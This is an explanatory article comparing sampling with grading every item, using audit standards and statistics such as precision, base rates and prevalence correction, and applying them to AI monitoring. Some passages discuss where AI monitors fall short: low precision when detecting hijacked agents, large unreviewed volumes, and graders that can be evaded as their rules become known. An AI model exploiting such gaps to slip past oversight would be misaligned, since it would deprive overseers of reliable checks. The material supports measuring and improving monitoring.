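# Testing every item with an automated grader instead of a sample, in financial audits and AI monitoring

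## What it means to test everything instead of a sample

Full-population testing means testing every item in a population instead of a sample. The population is the full set of items that a conclusion is about, such as a company's sales entries for a year or a month of conversations between an AI system and its users. People cannot read that many items one by one, so they use a grader, which is any automated test that scores or labels items. A grader can be as simple as a rule that matches invoices to payments or as complicated as a language model given written instructions. Much of the vocabulary for this kind of testing comes from financial auditors, who were choosing between samples and complete checks long before they had software to help.

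### What an auditor concludes, and from which items

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. According to the *Description of the auditor's responsibilities for the audit of the financial statements* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, the auditor aims for "reasonable assurance" that the statements as a whole are free from material misstatement, whether through fraud or error. This is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. For example, a taxi fare recorded in the wrong ledger account is not material, but it is material if a tenth of the reported revenue for the year never existed.

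An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement in the accounts issues an unmodified opinion. If there are material misstatements, the auditor issues a qualified opinion when they are not pervasive and an adverse opinion when they are. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, and who thinks the undetected misstatements could be both material and pervasive, declines to give an opinion. A sample can be good enough because none of these outcomes requires the auditor to find every wrong entry.

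An auditor gathering evidence about an account has to decide which entries to look at. US auditors of public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, gives them three options.

- **All items.** This can suit a population of a few large items, or a serious risk that no smaller selection would address. It can also suit a procedure that software can run effectively on everything.
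- **Specific items.** The auditor picks entries for some characteristic, such as every entry above a certain amount or every entry that looks suspicious. The auditor cannot project the results to the rest of the population.
- **An audit sample.** The auditor tests less than 100 percent of the items in order to learn something about all of them.

The rule against projecting from specific items is important for automated testing. An auditor who examines the forty strangest invoices and finds ten wrong cannot conclude that a quarter of all invoices are wrong, or that the ordinary-looking ones are right.

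An auditor who tests a sample projects the errors found in it to the whole population, so every item must have had a chance of selection. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US sampling standard, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, which makes 50 items, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Dividing $3,000 by the fraction sampled, 0.05, gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. The auditor then compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement, which is the most error the account could contain, alongside errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements materially wrong. If an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, a projection of $10,000 makes the auditor fairly confident that the true misstatement is below that limit. If the projection is just under $50,000, the true misstatement could easily exceed it.

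### From every entry to a sample, and back

Victorian auditors were supposed to check every item. A court described this as their duty in 1885, and textbooks gave similar advice, though historians disagree about how often auditors did it. The courts soon became more relaxed. *Accountants' Legal Responsibility* (Levy, 1954) reprints the 1895 judgment in the London and General Bank case, which accepted that very little inquiry may be enough where nothing arouses suspicion. The judge observed that people in business check "a few cases at haphazard" and, if those are right, assume that similar ones are too. Auditors call this test checking. It involves no random selection and no calculation of how far off the result might be.

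Detailed checking nonetheless lasted a long time. Using oral histories, questionnaires and the trade press, Matthews (2006) found that until the 1960s the typical British audit still consisted of comparing entries with vouchers and checking postings and additions. Auditors then began to rely on sampling and on their clients' own systems, which Matthews attributes to clients becoming larger and more professional.

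Accountants knew of the case for random sampling by 1933, according to the US National Research Council's *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, but it was technically difficult to apply to money amounts. Most entries in most accounts are correct, so a sample may well contain no errors. The usual formula estimates uncertainty from how much the errors in the sample vary. If there are none, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, as if the auditor had proved the whole account correct. Kenneth Stringer of Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began working on sampling in the late 1950s and, with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University, devised a method that gives a sensible inference about total error even when the sample contains no errors. This was apparently the first version of monetary unit sampling, which draws individual dollars instead of individual entries, so that a $10,000 invoice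 is about a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $100 one.

Another motive was legal. Tucker and Lordi (1997), in *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession to investigate the use...*, report that some people doubted whether traditional samples would hold up in court if a statistician challenged them.

Modern audit samples are small. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large international firms. The firms' policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items for testing whether a company's internal controls work, and they mostly used 10 to 100 items for testing recorded amounts. For the *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), FRC staff ran one scenario through the sample-size calculators of seven large UK firms. For a £31.5 million population in the top risk category, with no assurance from other tests, the calculators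 gave samples of 71 to 79 items.

The question reopened when companies moved their records into electronic systems, because a program can check every line of a ledger stored as a file. Audit data analytics is software that analyses a company's records to plan an audit or gather evidence for it. The Journal of Accountancy's *Data analytics helps auditors gain deep insight* (2015) raised the prospect of testing complete sets of data. A decade later, Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling?* (2025) called full-population testing a "practical necessity" for UK firms.

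Regulators' evidence is more mixed than the trade press suggests. PCAOB research described in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) found that auditors sometimes analyse every transaction in an account, mainly to identify risks, such as which customers or locations need a closer look. Some auditors also increasingly use software to test the details of all items. In the UK, the FRC found that sampling was still prevalent in 2023. One firm imagined sampling becoming a last resort, but others still got most of their evidence from testing individual items, and some had clients whose data was too poor for the software.

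### What full coverage removes

Auditors divide the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion into two kinds. The first, sampling risk, is the possibility that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than they would have by applying the same test, in the same way, to every item. It comes from sampling error, which is the difference between a sample's result and the population's caused by checking only some items. Larger samples reduce sampling risk, and testing everything eliminates it.

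Non-sampling risk is the part of audit risk that does not come from sampling. The PCAOB warns in its sampling standard that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still fail to detect a material misstatement. The procedure may be wrong for the purpose. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in the ledger will not reveal debts that nobody entered there. The auditor may also examine a document containing a misstatement and not recognise it. Testing every item helps with neither problem. The PCAOB also says, of audit evidence in general, that more of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality.

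Testing every record can still leave errors undetected. In *A Full Population Auditing Method Based on Machine Learning* (2022), researchers at Xiamen University trained a model on 14,681 travel expense records from 2020 at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise. The model predicted which ledger account an expense belonged in from details such as the document type. The researchers then ran it on 10,738 records from 2021 and treated every disagreement between the model and the bookkeepers as an anomaly. This left no sampling risk for those records, but it tested only whether each expense had gone to the right account. An invented trip would pass if the bookkeeper had posted it to the usual account, and a mistake that the bookkeepers made consistently in 2020 would become part of the pattern the model learned. The test also did not cover the full population, because the researchers left out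 kinds of travel business that were new in 2021, which are surely among the entries an auditor would most want to see.

Grader error, meaning wrong labels from a grader, is one part of non-sampling risk. Unlike sampling error, it does not shrink as more items are graded. A rule that misreads one supplier's invoices will misread them in a sample of sixty and in a population of six million.

According to the PCAOB's standard, adequate planning and supervision, together with a well-run firm, can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level. (An amended version of that paragraph of the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026.) The claim is easier to believe when trained, supervised staff read sixty documents than when software labels millions of items, most of which no person will look at.

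### The same choice in AI monitoring

Companies that run AI services have a similar problem, because users have far more conversations with a popular chatbot than any staff could read. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision, also leave long records of their actions. So companies use a monitor, an automated grader that reads an AI system's conversations or actions. The monitor flags items that seem to need attention, and people read some or all of those.

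OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, or step-by-step records of an agent's work, in about five months, according to the news report *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. Around 1,000 conversations went to people for review, many of them from staff who were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. IT Brief UK adds that less than 0.1 percent of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, which at this volume could still mean tens of thousands of trajectories. The monitor therefore checked nearly everything the agents did, while people read only a tiny fraction of it. The 1,000 conversations were what auditors call specific items, not a sample, so reading them could not show how much the monitor had missed in the rest.

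Four numbers describe how a grader performs on a population. Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations, 20 of them are bad, and a monitor grades them all with the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, here 2 percent (20 out of 1,000). The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of bad items that the grader flags, here 90 percent (18 out of 20). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 5 percent (49 out of 980). Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here only about 27 percent (18 out of 67).

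People often mix up the last two. Nearly three-quarters of the flags here are wrong, not the 5 percent that the false-positive rate might suggest, because harmless conversations far outnumber bad ones. Precision therefore depends on the population as well as on the grader. If only 2 conversations in 1,000 were bad, the same monitor would have a precision of about 3.5 percent.

A base rate of 2 percent is realistic for some accounting records. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* gives a median error rate of 2.4 percent for 55 data sets on customers' debts and 15.4 percent for 26 on inventory. The researchers had chosen data with plenty of errors, so typical rates may well be lower.

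The share of items flagged is also a poor estimate of the share that are bad. The monitor in the table flagged 6.7 percent of conversations when 2 percent were bad, and at the same rates it would still flag 6.7 percent if it graded ten million. People have to review the flagged items to find out which ones are bad. The word "exception" is best kept for a flagged item that still looks wrong after someone has ruled out faults in the test and the data, although auditors often use it for any difference a test finds. Ruling out those faults takes time, and the audit budget, which is the number or share of items people can review, is usually small. With a budget of 30 conversations, the reviewers in this example would get through fewer than half of the 67 flags, and they would not open the 933 unflagged conversations, which include the two bad ones the monitor missed.

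## The statistics of a perfect sample and an imperfect grader

Suppose a population has 1,000,000 items and 100 of them are bad, a base rate of 0.01 percent. The items could be payments, where the bad ones go to invented suppliers, or chatbot conversations, where the bad ones are about building weapons. One way to look for the bad items is to have people check a random sample. For simplicity, we assume at first that they judge every item correctly. Another way is to run an automated grader on all million items. Suppose this grader has a catch rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

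### How large a perfect sample has to be

Write p for the base rate. An item drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n random items are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad item is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Food inspectors use the same formula. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) shows that 300 samples give a 95 percent chance of finding a violation when 1 percent of the population is in violation. Auditors call this kind of search discovery sampling. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, they use it when they expect very few errors and want to know whether there are any.

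If 1 in 10,000 items is bad, a sample of 500 has only about a 5 percent chance of including a bad one. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires a sample of about 30,000, or 3 percent of a population of one million.

The rule of three is a quick way to get that second number. Aslam, Popa and Rivest explain in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, a paper about checking election results, that a sample big enough to contain three bad items on average will contain at least one about 95 percent of the time. For a given base rate, the size of the population doesn't matter. They compare this to sand in which a fixed share of the grains are black. A handful is enough to find a black grain, whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. So a billion items with the same base rate would also need a sample of about 30,000. But if the same 100 bad items were spread among ten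 million items, the sample would have to be ten times as large.

The formula assumes that reviewers return each item to the pile before drawing the next. In practice they don't check the same item twice, so they can use a slightly smaller sample. With 10 bad precincts among 400, the rule of three gives a sample of 120, but 103 would be enough. In the million-item population, the difference is only about 500 items out of 30,000.

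A small audit sample can therefore be reasonable for testing internal controls and still be very unlikely to catch rare fraud. Christensen and colleagues surveyed large audit firms and found policies that implied samples of 22 to 59 items for these tests. In the FSIS table, a sample of 22 gives a 90 percent chance of finding a failure if 10 percent of items fail, and a sample of 59 gives a 95 percent chance if 5 percent fail. Auditors care about failure rates of roughly that size. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor might tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent or a bit less when relying heavily on a control with no other tests of it, and 10 percent or more otherwise. If 1 item in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 59 has a 0.6 percent chance of including one.

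All of this assumes that whoever checks an item gets it right. Aslam and colleagues make the same assumption and admit that it is a simplification, since machine counts and hand recounts of ballots in New Hampshire typically differed by 0.5 to 1 percent. People who read invoices or conversations make mistakes too. If they wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand, they would flag about 3 bad items and 30 harmless ones in a sample of 30,000. Rechecking 33 items more carefully takes little time, so false alarms from a human-checked sample are fairly easy to clear up. Bad items that the reviewers passed as harmless are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to look at them again.

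### What the grader flags

Write q for the share of all items that the grader flags:

q = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

In the example, the grader flags 90 of the 100 bad items and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, for a total of 10,089 flags. Its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9 percent. A reviewer who works through the flags will open about 111 harmless items for every bad one.

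Only about 0.9 percent of the flagged items are bad, but that is still about 89 times the rate in the whole population. If people read 500 flagged items chosen at random, they can expect to find four or five bad ones and have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Reading 500 random items from the whole population gives them a 5 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, they need to read about 330 flagged items, compared with 30,000 random items from the population. Reviewers can do better still by starting with the highest-scoring items, if the grader produces scores and the highest scores mark the most suspicious items.

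Finding all 90 of the bad items that the grader flagged means reading all 10,089 flags. Even then, the 10 bad items it missed are among the 989,911 unflagged ones, where only about 1 item in 99,000 is bad.

### The base-rate fallacy

Mistaking a low false-positive rate for high precision is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how rare bad items are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out its consequences for software that monitors computer systems for break-ins.

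Axelsson starts with a medical test whose numbers are close to those of the grader above, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. The main example is a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day each leave traces in about ten records, so 20 of the million records are bad. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70 percent of intrusions at that false-positive rate, 58 percent of alarms are real. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2 percent of alarms are real.

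Precision depends much less on the catch rate than on the false-positive rate. Raising the catch rate from 70 to 100 percent raises precision by eight points, while a hundredfold increase in the false-positive rate ruins it. Axelsson concluded that a detector of rare events is limited by how often it flags harmless ones.

The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. People might then leave alarms unread even when there were few enough for one person to investigate easily.

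When Axelsson compared published test results with the target, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, but on test data that may not have resembled real traffic. The base rate in the calculation was an assumption, as Axelsson acknowledged, and so was the decision to count ten records as one event. Different assumptions would change the target, but no plausible change would be large enough for a detector that misses it by a factor of a thousand to meet it.

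Unflagged items are misleading in the opposite direction. In the million-item example, an unflagged item has a 99.999 percent chance of being harmless, but any item had a 99.99 percent chance before grading. A company could truthfully say that almost everything its monitor passed was harmless, but this would be almost as true of a monitor that flagged nothing.

AI monitors have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored a random attack above a random harmless run about 88 percent of the time, which many researchers would call a decent result. When its alarm threshold was set to catch 80 percent of attacks and attacks made up 2 percent of runs, 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up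 0.1 percent of runs, the calculated share of correct alerts would be 0.4 percent.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless item. At the 2 percent base rate, the same detector had a precision of 11.7 percent when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9 percent when they were all hard cases that resembled attacks. A false-positive rate is therefore an average over a particular mixture of harmless items, and it changes when the mixture does. Some researchers now routinely report precision at an assumed base rate, as in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misbehaviour by AI systems. This is more useful than the precision on a test set in which half the items are bad, as long as readers remember that the base rate is a guess.

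### Estimating how many items are bad

So far the aim has been to find bad items, but people often also want to know how many there are. The raw flag rate is least accurate as an estimate of this when bad items are rare. When 0.01 percent of the population is bad, the grader in the example flags 1.01 percent, which overstates the share of bad items about a hundredfold. It would flag 1 percent even if no items were bad.

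The raw flag rate can be too low as well as too high. False positives raise it and missed bad items lower it, and for this grader the two effects cancel when about 9 percent of items are bad. Above that, the flag rate is too low. If half the items were bad, the grader would flag 45.5 percent.

Whether an error of one percentage point matters depends on the question. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity*, a review of COVID-19 antibody surveys, works through a case in which an error of two points either way is acceptable. In that case, the raw rate is good enough for any test that is at least 99 percent accurate on both infected and uninfected people. A two-point margin is sensible if a tenth of a city has had the disease, but it is 200 times the base rate in the million-item example.

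Medical statisticians have a standard repair. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the adjustment, which comes from rearranging the formula for q. The flag rate equals the false-positive rate plus p times the gap between the catch rate and the false-positive rate, so:

p = (q − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, the corrected rate is (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or exactly 0.01%. The correction therefore recovers the number of bad items, 100, from the 10,089 flags without anyone reading the flagged items.

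The correction gives the right answer only if the company knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. Suppose the true rate is 1 percent but the company believes it is 0.95 percent. The estimate becomes 0.07 percent, or about 660 bad items instead of 100. If the company believes the rate is 1.05 percent, the estimate is minus 460 bad items. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of items flagged, and the two are so close that a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them. An error in the catch rate matters much less here. If the company believes the catch rate is 80 percent when it is 90, the estimate is 113 bad items.

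*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data fit anything from no infections to nearly 10 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which the researchers took from another study in which the test was positive for one of 32 people without HIV.

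Correcting for an AI grader's errors can also produce a negative rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. A common response is to replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a grader to find similar comments by different reviewers. It reports zero whenever the flag rate is below the grader's measured false-positive rate of 3.2 percent, which is based on three mistakes in 94 labelled pairs. Zero is a possible rate, but readers who see "0 percent" in a table may well take it as evidence that there was nothing to find.

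The correction also divides by the gap between the catch rate and the false-positive rate. In the example the gap is 0.89, which is large enough to cause no trouble. If the grader is barely better than guessing, the gap is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this gap for AI judges marking answers to exam questions. One judge had a gap of 0.53 on biology answers from one model and only 0.18 on answers from another. A grader's error rate measured on one population may therefore be wrong for the next. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the error rates from one model to correct the other's score led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler also cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth,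 on average, than the raw rate.

### Why grading more items does not help

Larger samples reduce sampling error but not grader error. If the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless items, the number of false flags grows in proportion to the number of items graded. Running the example grader on 10,000 random items gives a flag rate of about 1.01 percent, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Running it on all million items gives exactly 1.01 percent. The extra grading makes the flag rate more precise, but that rate still includes the false flags, so it doesn't measure the share of items that are harmful.

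The limit remains even after the flag rate is corrected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected estimate. One part of the uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the AI judge grades more items. The rest depends on how many items people have labelled to measure the judge's error rates, so after enough grading, only more human labels can make the estimate more precise.

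Plentiful but unrepresentative data cause a similar problem. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng looked at surveys of American voters' support for Donald Trump in which the people who answered were slightly unrepresentative of those who voted. An estimate from 2.3 million answers would have had the same mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) as one from a random sample of about 400 people. The error in those surveys came from who responded, not from wrong labels, but the same comparison can be made for a grader. In the million-item example, the raw flag rate has about the same mean squared error as an estimate from one perfectly judged random item. That single item would give an estimated base rate of 0 percent almost every time, which is closer to the truth than 1.01 percent is.

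Sometimes a grader cannot detect a whole class of problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and the automated check meant to stop faulty versions of it. The check flagged none of a batch of 100 test conversations, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. The language model that scored the conversations often recorded problems, including a suspected bug in 125 of a later set of 220, but the developers had never connected its scores to the check, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Running more conversations would not have made the check detect these defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot help either, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero when a check flags neither bad items nor good ones.

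An unchanged grader can also make more errors over time as people learn how to evade it. A fraudster, for example, can keep every payment below the amount that triggers a rule. Axelsson noted that detection rates in one large test fell sharply when the attacks were of kinds new to the detectors. A random sample is much harder to evade because nobody knows in advance which items the reviewers will draw.

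### Which method suits which aim

The table shows results for the same grader, with its 90 percent catch rate and 1 percent false-positive rate, at three base rates. The last column gives the estimate corrected using a false-positive rate of 0.95 percent instead of the true 1 percent.

| Base rate | Chance that 500 random items include a bad one | Share of items flagged | Precision | Corrected estimate, false-positive rate slightly wrong |
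|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 1.01% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.89% | 48% | 1.06% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 18.8% | 96% | 20.04% |

The grader is much better than a random sample at finding rare bad items. Even a sample of 30,000 items would turn up only about three of the 100 bad ones. The grader's low precision means that people have to read many flagged items that turn out to be fine, but this is worth the time if one bad item does enough damage.

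When bad items are common, a sample contains enough of them to learn what is going wrong. If a fifth of the population is bad, 500 random items contain about 100 bad ones. The grader is still useful if somebody has to deal with each bad item. It would flag 180,000 of the 200,000 bad items, with only 8,000 false alarms.

Both methods work for estimating the rate of a common problem. A perfect sample of 500 would estimate a 20 percent base rate to within about 3.5 points either way. As the table shows, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate barely changes the corrected grader's estimate, but the catch rate now matters. Assuming a catch rate of 80 percent when it is really 90 raises the estimate from 20 to 22.5 percent.

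Lee and colleagues worked out when the grader is the better choice for this purpose. They suppose that people can label a fixed number of items. Those labels can either be used directly as a random sample, or be used to measure the grader's error rates and correct its verdicts on an unlimited number of items. Under their condition, the corrected grader in the example is better when between about 1.4 and 88 percent of items are bad. Less accurate graders have a narrower range or none at all. On a large set of human votes about which of two chatbot answers was better, none of the seven AI judges they tested was good enough to beat the human labels alone, although one did so on an easier set. There are also ways to combine the human labels with the grader's verdicts instead of choosing between them.

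Rare problems are the hardest to estimate, but a small sample can give an upper limit on how common they are. By the rule of three, if 500 random items are all harmless, the base rate is probably below 0.6 percent. An auditor who can tolerate errors in 5 percent of items can stop after checking 59 random items if all are correct. A company that needs to know whether its million conversations included 100 dangerous ones or 660 must check far more. Reading 10,000 random conversations would usually be enough, since they would contain about one dangerous conversation in the first case and six or seven in the second. To distinguish the two cases from the flag rate alone, the company would have to know the grader's false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, which would take human labels on roughly 160,000 harmless conversations.

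## How a small human-checked sample can correct a grader

A company can have an automated grader check every item and have people check a small random sample of the same items. The human checks let the company estimate how well the grader performs on those items, instead of relying on a false-positive rate from another study that may not apply. We assume for now that the human reviewers are always right.

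### Sampling both the flagged and the unflagged items

The simplest design is two-phase sampling. The grader labels every item as flagged or unflagged, and people then review a random sample from each group. To estimate the total number of bad items, they multiply the share of bad items in each sample by the size of the group it came from and add the two results.

In the million-item example, the grader flags 10,089 items, of which 90 are bad, and leaves 989,911 unflagged, of which 10 are bad. If people review 1,000 items from each group, they will find about nine bad items in the flagged sample and almost certainly none in the unflagged sample. Scaling up these results gives an estimate of about 91 bad items in total, close to the true 100.

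The guarantee that comes with this estimate is much weaker. By the rule of three, finding no bad items in a sample of 1,000 shows with 95 percent confidence only that at most about 0.3 percent of the unflagged items are bad. In a group this large, that could be nearly 3,000 bad items, when the true number is ten. Even if people had read every flagged item and knew that the grader had caught 90 bad ones, they could only guarantee a catch rate of about 3 percent.

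*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, for any filter that selects some items for review and discards the rest, no method that checks only the selected items can put a useful limit on what the filter missed. Two populations could have identical flagged items even if every unflagged item is harmless in one and bad in the other. People who read only the flagged items couldn't tell the two populations apart.

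To show with 95 percent confidence that a grader missed fewer than m bad items among N unflagged ones, people have to check a random sample of about 3N/m unflagged items and find no bad ones. In the example, ruling out 100 or more missed items takes a sample of about 29,000 with no bad items. Even if the grader had missed only ten, a sample of that size would have no bad items only about three times in four.

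Any valid method needs labels in proportion to N/m, even if people have already read all the flagged items and choose each new item in light of the earlier ones. In the proof, m bad items are hidden at random among the unflagged ones. If people read far fewer than N/m items, they will probably read none of the hidden ones, and the method will then give the same verdict as if those items were not there. For the 100-item target, a method with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction needs at least 8,900 labels on average.

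The results are much better when the items people want to find are common. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. People read 300 of the discarded sentences and find nothing relevant, then read 500 of the selected ones and find 100 relevant ones. With 95 percent confidence, the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences and caught at least 4,983, so it caught at least 85.3 percent of them. If people had found one relevant sentence among the 300, the limit on missed sentences would have risen to 1,287.

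These guarantees hold only if the developers finalized the grader before anyone saw the labels. If they read the missed items and adjust the grader to catch them, they need a fresh sample to test the new version.

### Elusion testing in legal review

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read in full, so law firms use software to select documents for lawyers to review. In an elusion test, lawyers draw a random sample from the documents the software rejected and count the relevant ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe one of their bounds as an exact version of this test. When the sample contains no relevant documents, the bound also uses the same calculation as a factory inspection plan that accepts a shipment only if a random sample has no defects.

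The elusion rate is the share of documents in the rejected pile that are relevant. A low elusion rate is no more reassuring than a low share of bad items among unflagged ones. If 1 percent of a collection is relevant and the software misses relevant documents equal to 0.5 percent of the collection, it has missed half of what it was supposed to find. To put a limit on the catch rate, lawyers also need to know how many relevant documents the software found, either by reading everything it selected or by sampling that pile too.

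### A two-phase design on company filings

In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) used a two-phase design to estimate how much of large US companies' writing about AI describes AI they already use. A keyword search of filings from 2017 to 2025 found 26,279 passages about AI. A small language model graded all of them, and a human annotator labelled 1,000.

The first 200 of those came from a pilot. Karasan drew the other 800 at random within 150 groups, defined by the model's verdict, the period, the type of filing and the company's sector. The model graded each passage three times, and Karasan sampled more heavily where the runs disagreed. The annotator checked 200 of the 447 passages that the model had rejected despite at least one vote in favour, but only 350 of the 22,703 with no votes in favour. Each checked passage counted for the number of passages it represented, which averaged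 about 2 for the disputed rejections and 65 for the unanimous ones.

Based on the model's labels alone, 11.6 percent of passages described AI in use. The corrected share was 16.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 14.0 to 19.0. The model had wrongly flagged an estimated 590 passages and missed 1,886, or 43 percent of those it should have found. The share fell by about half after 2022 in both the raw and corrected figures, so the model alone would have given a similar trend.

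Karasan also used the 1,000 labels to refine the model's instructions, so the model's measured catch rate is probably too high. This does not affect the corrected share because, for the population as a whole, the model's verdicts cancel out of the formula. The result is a weighted average of the human labels, though the model helped decide which passages a person read.

### Adding the grader's verdicts to the estimate

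Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the grader's verdicts in the estimate itself. It starts with the grader's average over a large number of items and adds a correction from the items that people checked. Let f be the grader's verdict on an item (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) and y the human verdict (1 for bad, 0 for harmless). People check n random items, and another N items have only the grader's verdict:

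estimate = (average of f over the N items) + (average of y − f over the n items)

Suppose 20 percent of items are bad and the example grader flags 18.8 percent. People check 500 random items and find 10 bad ones that the grader missed and 4 harmless ones that it flagged. Adding the correction of (10 − 4)/500, or 1.2 percentage points, brings the estimate to 20 percent.

However poor the grader is, this estimate is right on average. How much it varies from one sample to the next is another matter:

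variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first term is negligible once the grader has labelled millions of items. The second depends on how often the grader and the human checkers disagree, and it can exceed the variance from using the human labels alone. If 0.01 percent of items are bad, false flags outnumber bad items by about 100 to 1, and the corrected estimate has about 100 times the variance of one based only on a human sample of the same size.

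The usual solution is to give the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = (average of y over the n items) + λ × (average of f over the N items − average of f over the n items)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate stays right on average for any weight chosen independently of the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) shows how to find the best weight from the data and proves that, with enough labels, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends this to items that come in clusters, such as several conversations with the same user.

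When N is much larger than n, the best weight is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), and the variance becomes:

variance = (Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ²)

ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones, and ρ² is the share of human labels that the grader saves. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels, and 0.5 saves a quarter. The table gives the savings for the example grader, which has a catch rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

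| Base rate | Correlation with human verdicts | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.65 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 83% |

The grader has the same error rates in every row. At a 20 percent base rate, combining its output with 500 human labels narrows the margin of error from about 3.5 points to 1.4. At a 0.01 percent base rate, the best weight for the grader's output is only 0.009, because nearly all its flags are false.

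### A limit on how many labels a model judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied language models that judge other models' answers, when correct verdicts are available for a few randomly chosen answers. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, it can reduce the number of correct verdicts needed by at most half, however many answers it grades.

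The proof has two steps. First, when all verdicts are yes or no and the labelled items are a random sample, no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so the saving cannot exceed ρ². Second, ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. This situation is common because people most want to evaluate the newest models, and the available judges are often older and weaker.

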